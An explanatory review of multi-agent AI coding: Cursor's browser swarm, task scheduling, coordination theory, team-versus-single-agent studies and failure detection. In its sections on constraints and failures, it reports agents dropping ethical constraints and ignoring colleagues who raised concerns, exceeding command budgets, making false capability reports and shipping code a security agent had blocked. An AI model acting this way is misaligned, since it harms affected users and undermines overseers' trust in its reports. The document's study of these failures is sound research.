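Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). A developer who tried it soon after the announcement couldn't build it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported 34 compiler errors and found no commit among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly. The project had also merged recent pull requests while continuous integration was failing.

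That is consistent with the constant error rate Lin describes, but worse than his description suggests. The developer suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. Lin's later demonstration shows them running its checks, so it is more likely that new errors appeared as quickly as the agents fixed old ones.

Within days, the browser project had build instructions and worked. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a post named after Lin's, describes building the browser and opening two websites. The pages were legible and looked mostly correct, but Google's buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. In the demonstration a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was off because an agent had decided to disable it until the engine was ready.

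A working browser can still be very hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. It estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The architecture scored 2.1 because the parts depend heavily on each other, so a change in one is more likely to break another.

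The firm sells the tool that produced these ratings and didn't test how well the browser displays pages. Cursor had also called the browser an experiment. But the low architecture score is still relevant to coordination, because the planners were supposed to divide the browser into parts that workers could change separately.

The developer behind the failed build then made a browser by directing a single Codex agent over three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, puts it at 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. The difference suggests that much of FastRender's code contributed little to the pages shown in the demonstrations. It isn't a fair test of one agent against thousands, though, because the smaller browser handles only basic page structure and styling, and FastRender's agents attempted much more.

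### Putting tasks in order

SPOQ is more orderly than Cursor's planners. The coordinating agent declares every dependency before work begins, and the harness calculates which tasks can run in parallel. The tasks and dependencies must form a directed acyclic graph, so no task can depend on itself, even through other tasks.

The calculation is a standard one called topological sorting. The harness puts every task without prerequisites in the first wave. It then removes these tasks from the graph, puts every task that no longer has prerequisites in the second wave, and repeats this until no tasks are left. The tasks in each wave run in parallel, and the next wave starts when all of them have finished.

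Suppose a project has four tasks. One worker doing them in turn needs 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 hours. With at least two workers, the timetable looks like this:

| Task | Hours | Needs | Wave | Runs with waves | Runs as soon as ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | – | 1 | Hours 0–2 | Hours 0–2 |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | Hours 0–3 | Hours 0–3 |
| C | 1 | A | 2 | Hours 3–4 | Hours 2–3 |
| D | 2 | B and C | 3 | Hours 4–6 | Hours 3–5 |

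The total time with waves is the sum of the longest task in each wave, here 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 hours. Task C could start after two hours, but it has to wait for B to finish because B is in an earlier wave, even though C doesn't need it. If the harness starts each task as soon as its own prerequisites are done, the project takes 5 hours. No schedule can be shorter, because B and D must run one after the other and together take 5 hours. The longest chain of dependent tasks, measured by total time, is called the critical path.

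Carbowitz and Kumar present the sum over waves as a lower limit on the project's duration, but the example shows that this limit applies only to schedules that wait for each wave to end before the next begins. They calculate a plan's speedup by dividing the one-worker time by the length of the critical path. In the example, this gives 8 / 5 = 1.6, but working in waves gives a speedup of only 8 / 6, or about 1.33.

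The advantage of waiting is that no agent is editing at the end of a wave, so the harness can build the whole project and check whether the pieces work together. If the build fails, SPOQ has a small, cheap model read the error messages and identify which tasks probably caused it. Finding the cause is harder when other workers keep changing the code, as they did at Cursor.

To measure the scheduler alone, Carbowitz and Kumar ran simulated tasks that only waited for a set time. Twenty independent tasks finished 14.3 times as fast as they would have one after another. The speedup fell to 5.2 times with dependencies three levels deep, and to 3.25 times with five levels. Total times were only 3 to 11% longer than the longest chain of dependent tasks, so running tasks in waves wasted little time in these graphs. But the three schedulers used for comparison, including one with a dependency queue,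 all ran one task at a time. The experiment therefore shows how much time parallel work can save, but doesn't test whether waves are slower than starting each task as soon as it is ready.

The gains shrank with real calls to a language model. On a machine that could handle two calls at once, the speedup was about 1.4 out of a possible 2. When the scheduler sent more requests than the machine could handle, run times became erratic, and some were close to those of running the tasks one by one. At Cursor, hundreds of agents compiling the browser at the same time overloaded the disks. A later version, divided into many separate packages, ran several times faster.

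A schedule also needs correct dependencies. If the planner omits D's dependency on C, the harness will start D too early. Across four software projects, SPOQ's structured planning scored 99.75 for covering the requirements, compared with 93 for ordinary planning by the same model. Its score for potential parallel work was 75.25, compared with 31. Both scores come from a fixed rubric applied to the plans. Structured planning also eliminated plans with circular dependencies.

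In a separate experiment on finished work, having a person review the plan cut defects from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. In an earlier experiment, however, the same method without that person left only 0.20 defects per task. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results vary this much between experiments and cover only a small set of projects.

### Changes that are correct separately and wrong together

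Isolated workers can't overwrite each other's files, but their changes can still contradict each other. For example, one worker might change a price function to return cents instead of euros and update every existing call to it, while a second worker adds an invoice page that treats the function's result as euros. The changes affect different lines, so Git merges them without a conflict. Each worker's tests pass on its own copy, but the merged program charges customers a hundred times the correct price.

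In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) examines why this happens even when every agent acts sensibly. One cause is missing information. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of valid actions when the true state of the project is *x*. The agent sees only an observation *y*, which may be the same for several states. Heng proves that an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every *y*, at least one action is valid in all the states that produce *y*. This is because an agent that follows a fixed rule does the same thing in all of those states.

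If there are *k* such states and each needs a different action, no agent can guarantee a success rate above 1/*k*, even by choosing at random. More reasoning doesn't help, and neither does discussion among agents that all lack the missing fact. In the example, the worker writing the invoice page sees the same old code whether or not another worker is changing the function to cents, so it can't work out which unit to use.

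Heng gave a model 40 logs in which three teams kept changing one setting and asked it to name the current version. The model was right every time when it could see the last change. When Heng hid that change, leaving three possible answers, the model was right in 12 to 17 cases, depending on how long it reasoned. Adding a verifying agent or taking a majority vote produced 13 correct answers. Adding one sentence that stated the current version made all 40 answers correct. A coordinating agent's brief is therefore more important than the number of workers it consults.

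Agents can also make agreements that are impossible to satisfy together, even when they collectively have all the relevant information. Suppose workers A, B and C agree on date formats in pairs. A and B agree to use the same format, as do B and C, but A and C agree to use different ones. Each agreement is workable on its own, but no choice of formats satisfies all three. Heng draws on an established result from database theory that checks between pairs are sufficient exactly when the overlaps between participants form a tree.

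In theory, this favours a coordinating agent that holds every shared decision and deals with each worker separately, because the overlaps then form a star, which is a kind of tree. Cursor's planners also formed a tree, but that tree describes reporting lines, not connections in the code. If three workers' code modules all call each other, the code still has a loop, and a planner that reads only the workers' handoffs may miss it.

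In another of Heng's experiments, agents matched terms between databases with different vocabularies. When each agent saw only one pair of vocabularies, the combined result contained contradictions in 9 of 40 cases. Checks on individual pairs caught none of them, while a check on the whole network caught all nine. However, the repair removed 47 matches to resolve them, and this slightly lowered overall accuracy.

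### What shared state has to do

Telling every agent about a shared limit may not be enough to enforce it. Heng gave teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the running total, the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When the harness counted the commands and blocked any after the 20th, all five teams stayed within the limit, and their progress on the task was no worse. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also worked.

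An earlier attempt at enforcement made no difference because the harness counted something other than the relevant commands. Shared state needs an owner that can refuse a change and that tracks the information needed to make that decision.

For changes to data or code, Heng recommends the version check that Cursor tried on its shared file. Each agent records the version of everything it relied on. When the agent submits a change, the harness accepts it only if none of those things have changed, and makes the check and the change in a single step. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. Heng tested this on a simulated help desk for a telephone company, changing a figure after the agent had read it. Ordinary policy checks let the agent act on the old figure in all ten runs, while the version check prevented this every time.

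Cursor's experience doesn't contradict this, because its version check protected a list of tasks and couldn't make agents choose the difficult ones. But applying the check to code is hard, because a language model may rely on anything in its context window, including a file it read an hour earlier. The harness therefore has to record much more than the files the agent edits. It will miss conflicts if it records too little and reject many harmless changes if it records everything.

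By the same reasoning, two tasks can safely run in parallel only if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. SPOQ's lists of files to be changed show when two tasks change the same file, but not when one task reads what the other changes. In the price example, the two workers edit different files, so the lists don't overlap, yet one worker relies on what the other changes. The planner has to notice that and declare a dependency.

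Heng's theorems hold generally, but the experiments are small. The budget result comes from five runs per method with one model, and the researcher planted the help-desk failures. None of the experiments involved merging code, where compilers and tests already catch some contradictions. A compiler would catch a call to a function's old name, but it would miss the price example if euros and cents were both plain numbers.

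### How Cursor's later swarm shares decisions

The closest evidence for code comes from Cursor's next system, which Lin described in the summer of 2026. He found that two planners sometimes implemented the same idea differently when neither had information about the other. Others had that information but kept reversing each other's changes. Planners now have to make design decisions themselves before delegating, and ensure that each question is decided in only one branch of the tree.

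They record these decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to it that the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the correction reaches the affected code through the references. When workers' edits conflict, a neutral agent merges them. This restores part of the integrator's job without making every change pass through a single agent. Cursor also brought back separate reviewing agents and replaced Git with its own version control system.

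Workers may now also break shared code on purpose when a central part needs to change. Lin had noticed that agents avoided touching such code even when they needed to change it. The worker making the change leaves a comment explaining why, and everything that relied on the old version stops compiling. Other agents see the errors, read the comment and update their own parts. In Heng's terms, the errors supply the missing information that something has changed.

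Lin compared the old and new systems by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the internet or the test suite that Cursor used for scoring. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. All four versions of the new system later passed every test.

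The two systems differed more in coordination than in their scores. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in its first two hours and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. One file accounted for 7,771 of them. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and its worst file had 47. The old system also built three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

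The new system made about one seventieth as many commits as the old one, or roughly 970 in two hours. This is far short of the peak of 1,000 commits a second that Lin advertises for the new system. Most of the old system's extra commits in this comparison were wasted effort, so the browser project's commit rate may also be a poor measure of progress.

Dividing the roles also let Cursor use cheaper models for most of the work. A run with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Using GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that a run with the same workers but Fable 5 as the planner cost $2,234. Fable 5 needed fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) to plan, but its workers used several times as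 many to carry out the plan. The total cost therefore depends heavily on how much work the plan creates for the workers.

Cursor changed many things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped. Lin suspects that the reviewing agents contributed a lot but doesn't report a run without them. He also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, because it got into runaway loops and he had no time to adapt the instructions, which suggests that the design needs adjusting for each model. With Fable 5 as the planner, the new code has 9,908 lines and the old has 64,305, so the new code is probably easier to maintain. But Cursor had taken only a first look at the version it published, and failing tests was not the browser's main problem either.

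## When a coordinating agent improves the result

Cursor only compared one team of agents with another. Researchers have compared teams with a single agent on the same budget, mostly outside software. Teams did best on work that splits into independent parts. On coding tasks, they have shown no clear advantage over a single agent so far, but those tasks were small enough for one agent to handle.

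### What a fair comparison requires

A team uses more computation than one agent, and extra computation improves results even without teamwork. In repeated sampling, for example, a model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons a team had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of them the team did no better than repeated sampling or did worse.

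One of the nine studies had five agents answer questions and then debate their answers. Averaged over 14 pairings of model and test, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time and the debate's result 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time, so the debate took more computation than the vote and was less accurate.

Five answers also use far fewer tokens than a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers cost as much as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds:

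*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

The first term counts the agents' own answers. The second counts the messages they read from each other in every round after the first, where *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. If prompts and answers are equally long, five agents debating for two rounds process as much text as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 independent answers. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

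Voting works for numbers and multiple-choice answers but not for code, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team of agents with independent attempts plus one final call to a model that reads them all and chooses or combines them.

A comparison can also be unfair if the agents have different information. A planner may outperform a single agent because it can search more documents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore kept the model, tools, prompt template and maximum output per call the same across five ways of coordinating agents. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions without web search. Two arrangements offered the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy, but no pairwise difference remained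 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Total computation also varied, and the researchers reported it but did not equalise it. The study is more useful as a model for future experiments than as a guide to choosing an arrangement.

### Five structures on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison, which they extended in 2026. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared five structures:

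- A single agent works alone.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns work to three workers, checks what they return and combines it, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a coordinating agent, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

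All structures had the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues write that they also matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, and gave the single agent more steps to make up for working alone. Their other figures don't fit this. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The single agent succeeded in 46.6% of cases and the centralised team in 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens. Teams therefore probably had more tokens to work with, which makes their losses to the single agent more convincing and their gains over it less so.

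The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two of the team structures:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
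| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Decentralised teams did best in web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, the change was −0.3%.

The financial questions could be divided among workers, with one reading company filings, another searching the news and a third assessing the effects on operations. Making an item in Minecraft, however, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third worker did necessary work.

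The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so the eight models made 160 attempts per structure on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised team solved two or three fewer than the single agent, a difference too small to mean much, and the independent team solved about 12 fewer. On Terminal-Bench, the centralised team solved ten or eleven fewer than the single agent.

### How far errors spread

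Kim and colleagues also estimated from the traces how much each structure amplified errors, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Kim and colleagues attribute the centralised teams' lower factor to the coordinating agent, which can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer.

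These amplification factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so the teams' failure rate was about 1.2 times as high. The amplification factor had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for the other measures of coordination. The success rates published beside the factors match averages over the four benchmarks outside software, so the factors may not apply to coding.

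Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. Contradictions occurred in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases when agents worked alone and in 9.1% in centralised teams. But communication between agents also causes errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers received messages from both the coordinating agent and each other.

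### What the coding studies add

Earlier coding results don't consistently favour teams either. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 methods with the same inputs and scoring. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, one model from the Qwen 2.5 family solved 93.9% when told to reason step by step, more than with any general-purpose team method. With a Llama model, the best general-purpose team method solved 87.8%, compared with 85.4% for a single answer. These models are now old, and the exercises don't require exploring a repository. *MASLab* also found that changing the scoring rule on a mathematics test cut one team's score from 79.0 to 25.6, so comparisons between papers that use different rules can be worthless.

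*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found that single agents wrote review comments and revised code in response to them about as well as teams of agents, sometimes better, and with less overhead.

Building software from scratch is closer to what Cursor does. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, tried ten team structures in 100 runs, measuring working features, time and cost. With the same task and model, changing the structure moved scores by more than 30 points and could double the time taken. A badly chosen structure can therefore hurt a team's results as much as a weaker model would. But the study averaged only ten runs per structure, spread over different tasks and models, which is too few to rank the structures reliably.

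Such cost measurements are rare. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) surveyed 25 papers and found no cost-adjusted comparisons across systems.

### When the team reaches its goal by dropping a constraint

A team of agents may score higher than a single agent but produce a worse result if the score leaves out something important. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with teams using the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct. "Aligned" here means following the model developer's published rules of behaviour.

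The researchers based the ten consultancy tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. For each task, agents with different roles exchanged emails and wrote a proposal. A model then graded the proposal's business value and how well it followed Claude's constitution, the rules Anthropic trains its models on.

The other two tasks were to build a news recommender and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The recommender had to attract as many views as possible from a collection that included misinformation, and the sepsis program had a limited budget. A project manager agent divided the work into tickets, and coding agents approved each other's changes. The researchers ran the finished programs and measured the recommender's views and share of misinformation,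 and the sepsis program's cost and missed cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' ethics scores were lower by 0.142 for the recommender, 0.154 for the sepsis program and 0.483 for the consultancy tasks. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but about 78% of the consultancy gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

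The researchers gave misinformation more expected views and made treating a patient eight times as expensive as discharging one, so that a program could score higher by ignoring the harm. The higher business scores therefore don't show that teams write better software.

Shen and colleagues trace the ethics gap to two problems they saw in the transcripts. First, workers reasoned about their own part of the task and tended to drop any constraint missing from their ticket. On the recommender task, single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a model's predictions alone in 37 of 50. Second, agents that could have corrected the problem did not. In one run, an agent proposed a way of choosing articles that maximised misinformation, and a colleague that had written a more balanced method approved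 it. In the consultancy tasks, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then left them out of later emails. Simple review steps did not eliminate the ethics gap.

With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap shrank to 0.045 in consultancy and 0.007 for the sepsis program, but didn't change for the recommender. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap. Good behaviour by a model working alone is therefore weak evidence that a team built from it will behave well. In software projects, a coordinating agent should repeat project-wide requirements, such as privacy or security rules, in every brief they affect.

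### Conditions for and against a coordinating agent

Work that exceeds one context window is the strongest theoretical case for a coordinating agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain when the opposite holds. Let *C* be everything the single agent can see, *M* the messages that agents derive from *C*, and *Y* the correct answer. Because *M* contains nothing about *Y* that isn't in *C*,

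*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with *C* could always write the messages itself and then answer as the team would. If it uses its context perfectly, its best possible answer is at least as good as the team's.

One study gave single agents and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts. At every token budget except the smallest, the single agent scored highest or was statistically indistinguishable from the best system. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate between agents and 34.2% for a team that split the question into parts and worked on them in parallel.

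The guarantee no longer applies when the context is so long or noisy that the agent overlooks relevant parts, or when the material doesn't fit in the context window. A worker with a short, clean brief may do better in those cases. Workers can also read different files and report facts that the others haven't seen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that messages can't add information if every agent already has the same evidence, though the extra reasoning may still help. But different evidence isn't enough by itself, since debating agents in *PACE*'s experiment scored below random guessing when the evidence was split among them. Large repositories contain more than one agent can read reliably, but the budget-matched studies used much smaller tasks. The case for coordination on very large projects therefore rests mostly on theory and on uncontrolled examples such as Cursor's.

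Dividing a project into separate tasks helps most when checking each one takes little work. Suppose a project has four independent parts and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, so repeating the whole project until it works takes about 4.2 attempts on average. If a test can check each part separately, the agents repeat only the parts that fail, which takes about 1.4 projects' worth of work on average. A single agent could do the same by testing each part before starting the next, but a coordinating agent can also have several workers proceed at once, each with a less crowded context.

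Sequential work removes the benefit of working in parallel, and heavy communication can outweigh the savings from parallel work. Kim and colleagues studied teams with different structures and estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one, but the figure for ten is an extrapolation because they tested no more than nine. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports the lowest token use per agent with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as the number of agents grew, and low use per agent doesn't mean the finished application was cheaper or better.

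A strong single model leaves less to gain, and discussion can even make its answers worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two probabilities. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a proportion *p* of agents start out right, discussion changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

A round of discussion lowers the share of agents that are right, *p*, when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the probability that a wrong agent becomes right and *b* is the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, that threshold is 60%. A group that starts with 50% of its agents right gains five percentage points in a round, while a group that starts at 80% loses ten. The model assumes that both probabilities stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion.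 A test that shows which answer works could make *b* much smaller.

Kim and colleagues estimate that, on their own tasks, more agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. When they account for all the results coming from just six benchmarks, the effect representing diminishing returns from more agents is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105). The effect that remains significant shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

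Their formula picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations they held back for testing. But when they applied it to web research with three newer models, it chose the hybrid structure every time, which was never the best. The best teams outperformed GPT-5.2 working alone by only 6.7%, and two Gemini 3 models working alone by about 40%. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate alone, at 45%, so its smaller gain fits the rule, but three models on one benchmark can't establish where the limit lies for coding. A software team would learn more by first measuring how often a single agent completes the team's tasks with the budget planned for several agents.

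## How failures in a running team are detected and traced

A team of agents can fail without any of them crashing. Suppose a coordinating agent leaves a requirement out of a brief, a worker builds the wrong feature, and a reviewing agent approves it after checking only that the code compiles. All three agents finish normally, so the harness records a successful run. A timer can detect a crashed agent, but detecting this failure requires examining what the agents did. Finding out which agent caused it is even harder.

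### What goes wrong

Most research on these failures builds on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. Six expert annotators studied traces from seven agent frameworks and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model then applied the labels to a larger set of more than 1,600 traces.

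*LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a system for monitoring agent teams, gives the three groups of modes as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and deficiencies in verification or termination:

| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop | about 44% |
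| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | about 32% |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or nothing; checking incorrectly | about 24% |

A specification failure occurs, for example, when a worker uses a Python 3.12 feature after its brief asked for code that runs on 3.9. Misalignment occurs when one worker discovers that a database column can be empty but doesn't tell another worker, whose export function then crashes on empty values. A verification failure occurs when a reviewing agent runs a discount function but never checks the amount.

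The shares come from older models. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, reused 1,048 of the MAST traces, all from systems running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The shares also measure how often each problem occurs, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that agents running Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed traces but also in 59% of successful ones. They verified something incorrectly in 66% of failed traces and only 14% of successful ones, and the gap in incorrect verification was similarly large for two other models.

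If half of all runs fail, an alarm that goes off whenever an agent repeats a step will be right 71 / (71 + 59) = 55% of the time, barely better than chance. An alarm for incorrect verification would be right 66 / (66 + 14) = 83% of the time. The second alarm is harder to build, however, because recognising an incorrect verification requires knowing the correct result, whereas the harness can easily count repeated steps.

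Two taxonomies from October 2026 put more weight on what happens after the first mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates in which agents exchanged answers for several rounds and still ended up wrong. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and the way they reached agreement was at fault in 83.4%. Most successful debates also contained mistakes, with at least one in 91.2% of the 500 studied. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

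In the same study, when the majority started out wrong, it ended up right in only about a third of cases. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving the agents a way to look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The debates included short programming exercises, but Pitre and colleagues caution that their material doesn't represent software agents that work through shared files and tools.

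In their traces, Huang and colleagues counted local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful traces and 75.2% of failed ones. The agent that made the error corrected it or found a way around it in about 35% of cases. A coordinating agent intervened in 9.8% of cases and another worker in 1.4%, while 17.6% of errors spread unresolved. Most of the remaining errors had little effect. In these systems, workers' self-correction was therefore more useful than supervision by other agents.

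For *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran agents in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor more than 2,500 times, with recent models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in its own container for a different person or organisation, with documents that the others couldn't see. The researchers identified 20 failure modes. No agent in the traces went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported that it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. When a worker makes a false report like this, the rest of the team tends to accept it and stop trying.

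Shekkizhar and colleagues' software scenarios also contain a failure that MAST's groups don't describe well. A security agent correctly marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped the code anyway. The verdict was only a message, and nothing in the harness prevented the release. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on analysis agents to tag most of the traces and make no claim about how common each failure is. Agents that share a repository can also rerun each other's tests, which agents in separate containers cannot do.

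### Most failures raise no alarm

A silent failure is a run that ends normally and looks successful but gives a wrong or incomplete result. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of several agent systems and found that 75.17% were silent. Most of these answers left out something the task required, and the rest contained a wrong fact. Another 15.96% of failures were empty answers. Only 6.38% were exceptions, which are errors the software itself reports, and 1.86% were timeouts.

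A harness that checks only for exceptions and timeouts would have detected about 8% of these failures. Rejecting empty answers as well would have raised that to about 24%. Detecting the rest requires assessing the content of the answer.

These proportions come largely from question answering with small models such as GPT-4o mini, so they shouldn't be applied directly to programming. Compilers and tests expose some coding errors that would go unnoticed in a written answer, but silent failures are still common in code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. A harness that counted submissions as successes would have missed all of that model's failures, which made up 56% of its runs.

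Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debugging the Debuggers*, had two professional software engineers examine 257 failed runs. The tasks were repairing code, carrying out office workflows and fixing faults in cloud services:

| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't adequately check the outcome | 83 |
| It mishandled a failing tool or command | 47 |
| It changed the wrong target or left the wrong final state | 42 |
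| The work broke down around submission | 35 |
| It repeated actions without making progress | 26 |
| The environment blocked it, for example through a missing dependency | 24 |

Even a perfect loop detector would have caught only about a tenth of these failures. In the largest group, agents stopped without confirming that their work was correct.

### Three layers of live detection

A harness can combine three kinds of detection, which differ greatly in what they cost and what they catch:

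| Layer | Detects | Cost | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and timeouts | Crashed, disconnected or frozen workers | Almost nothing | A responsive worker that writes wrong code |
| Rules for repetition and lack of progress | Loops, stalled runs, runaway spending | Little, since the harness already records the actions | Steady progress towards the wrong result |
| A model that reads the trace | Drift, ignored warnings, doubtful claims of completion | Many tokens and some delay | Plausible errors and facts that aren't in the trace |

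#### Dead workers

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program is still running. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a version for large groups with no central program watching every agent. Each agent periodically sends another a short message called a ping. If it gets no reply, it asks several other agents to try, in case only its own connection is broken. If none of them gets a reply, it waits for a set time and then tells the whole group to remove the silent agent. An agent that learns it has been removed announces itself again.

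With reliable connections, the expected time until some agent detects a failure is

*T* × *e* / (*e* − 1) ≈ 1.58*T*

where *T* is the interval between pings and *e* is about 2.718. Pings every ten seconds therefore detect a dead agent after about 16 seconds on average, before the extra waiting time. Shorter intervals detect failures sooner but create more traffic.

A reply to a ping shows only that the software around the agent is running. The model may have stopped producing anything useful, so harnesses also use timeouts on output, like the one in Claude Code that restarts a stalled agent. A timeout has to be longer than the longest time a working agent goes without output. If a project's tests take twelve minutes and the timeout is ten, the harness will keep killing healthy agents just before they finish.

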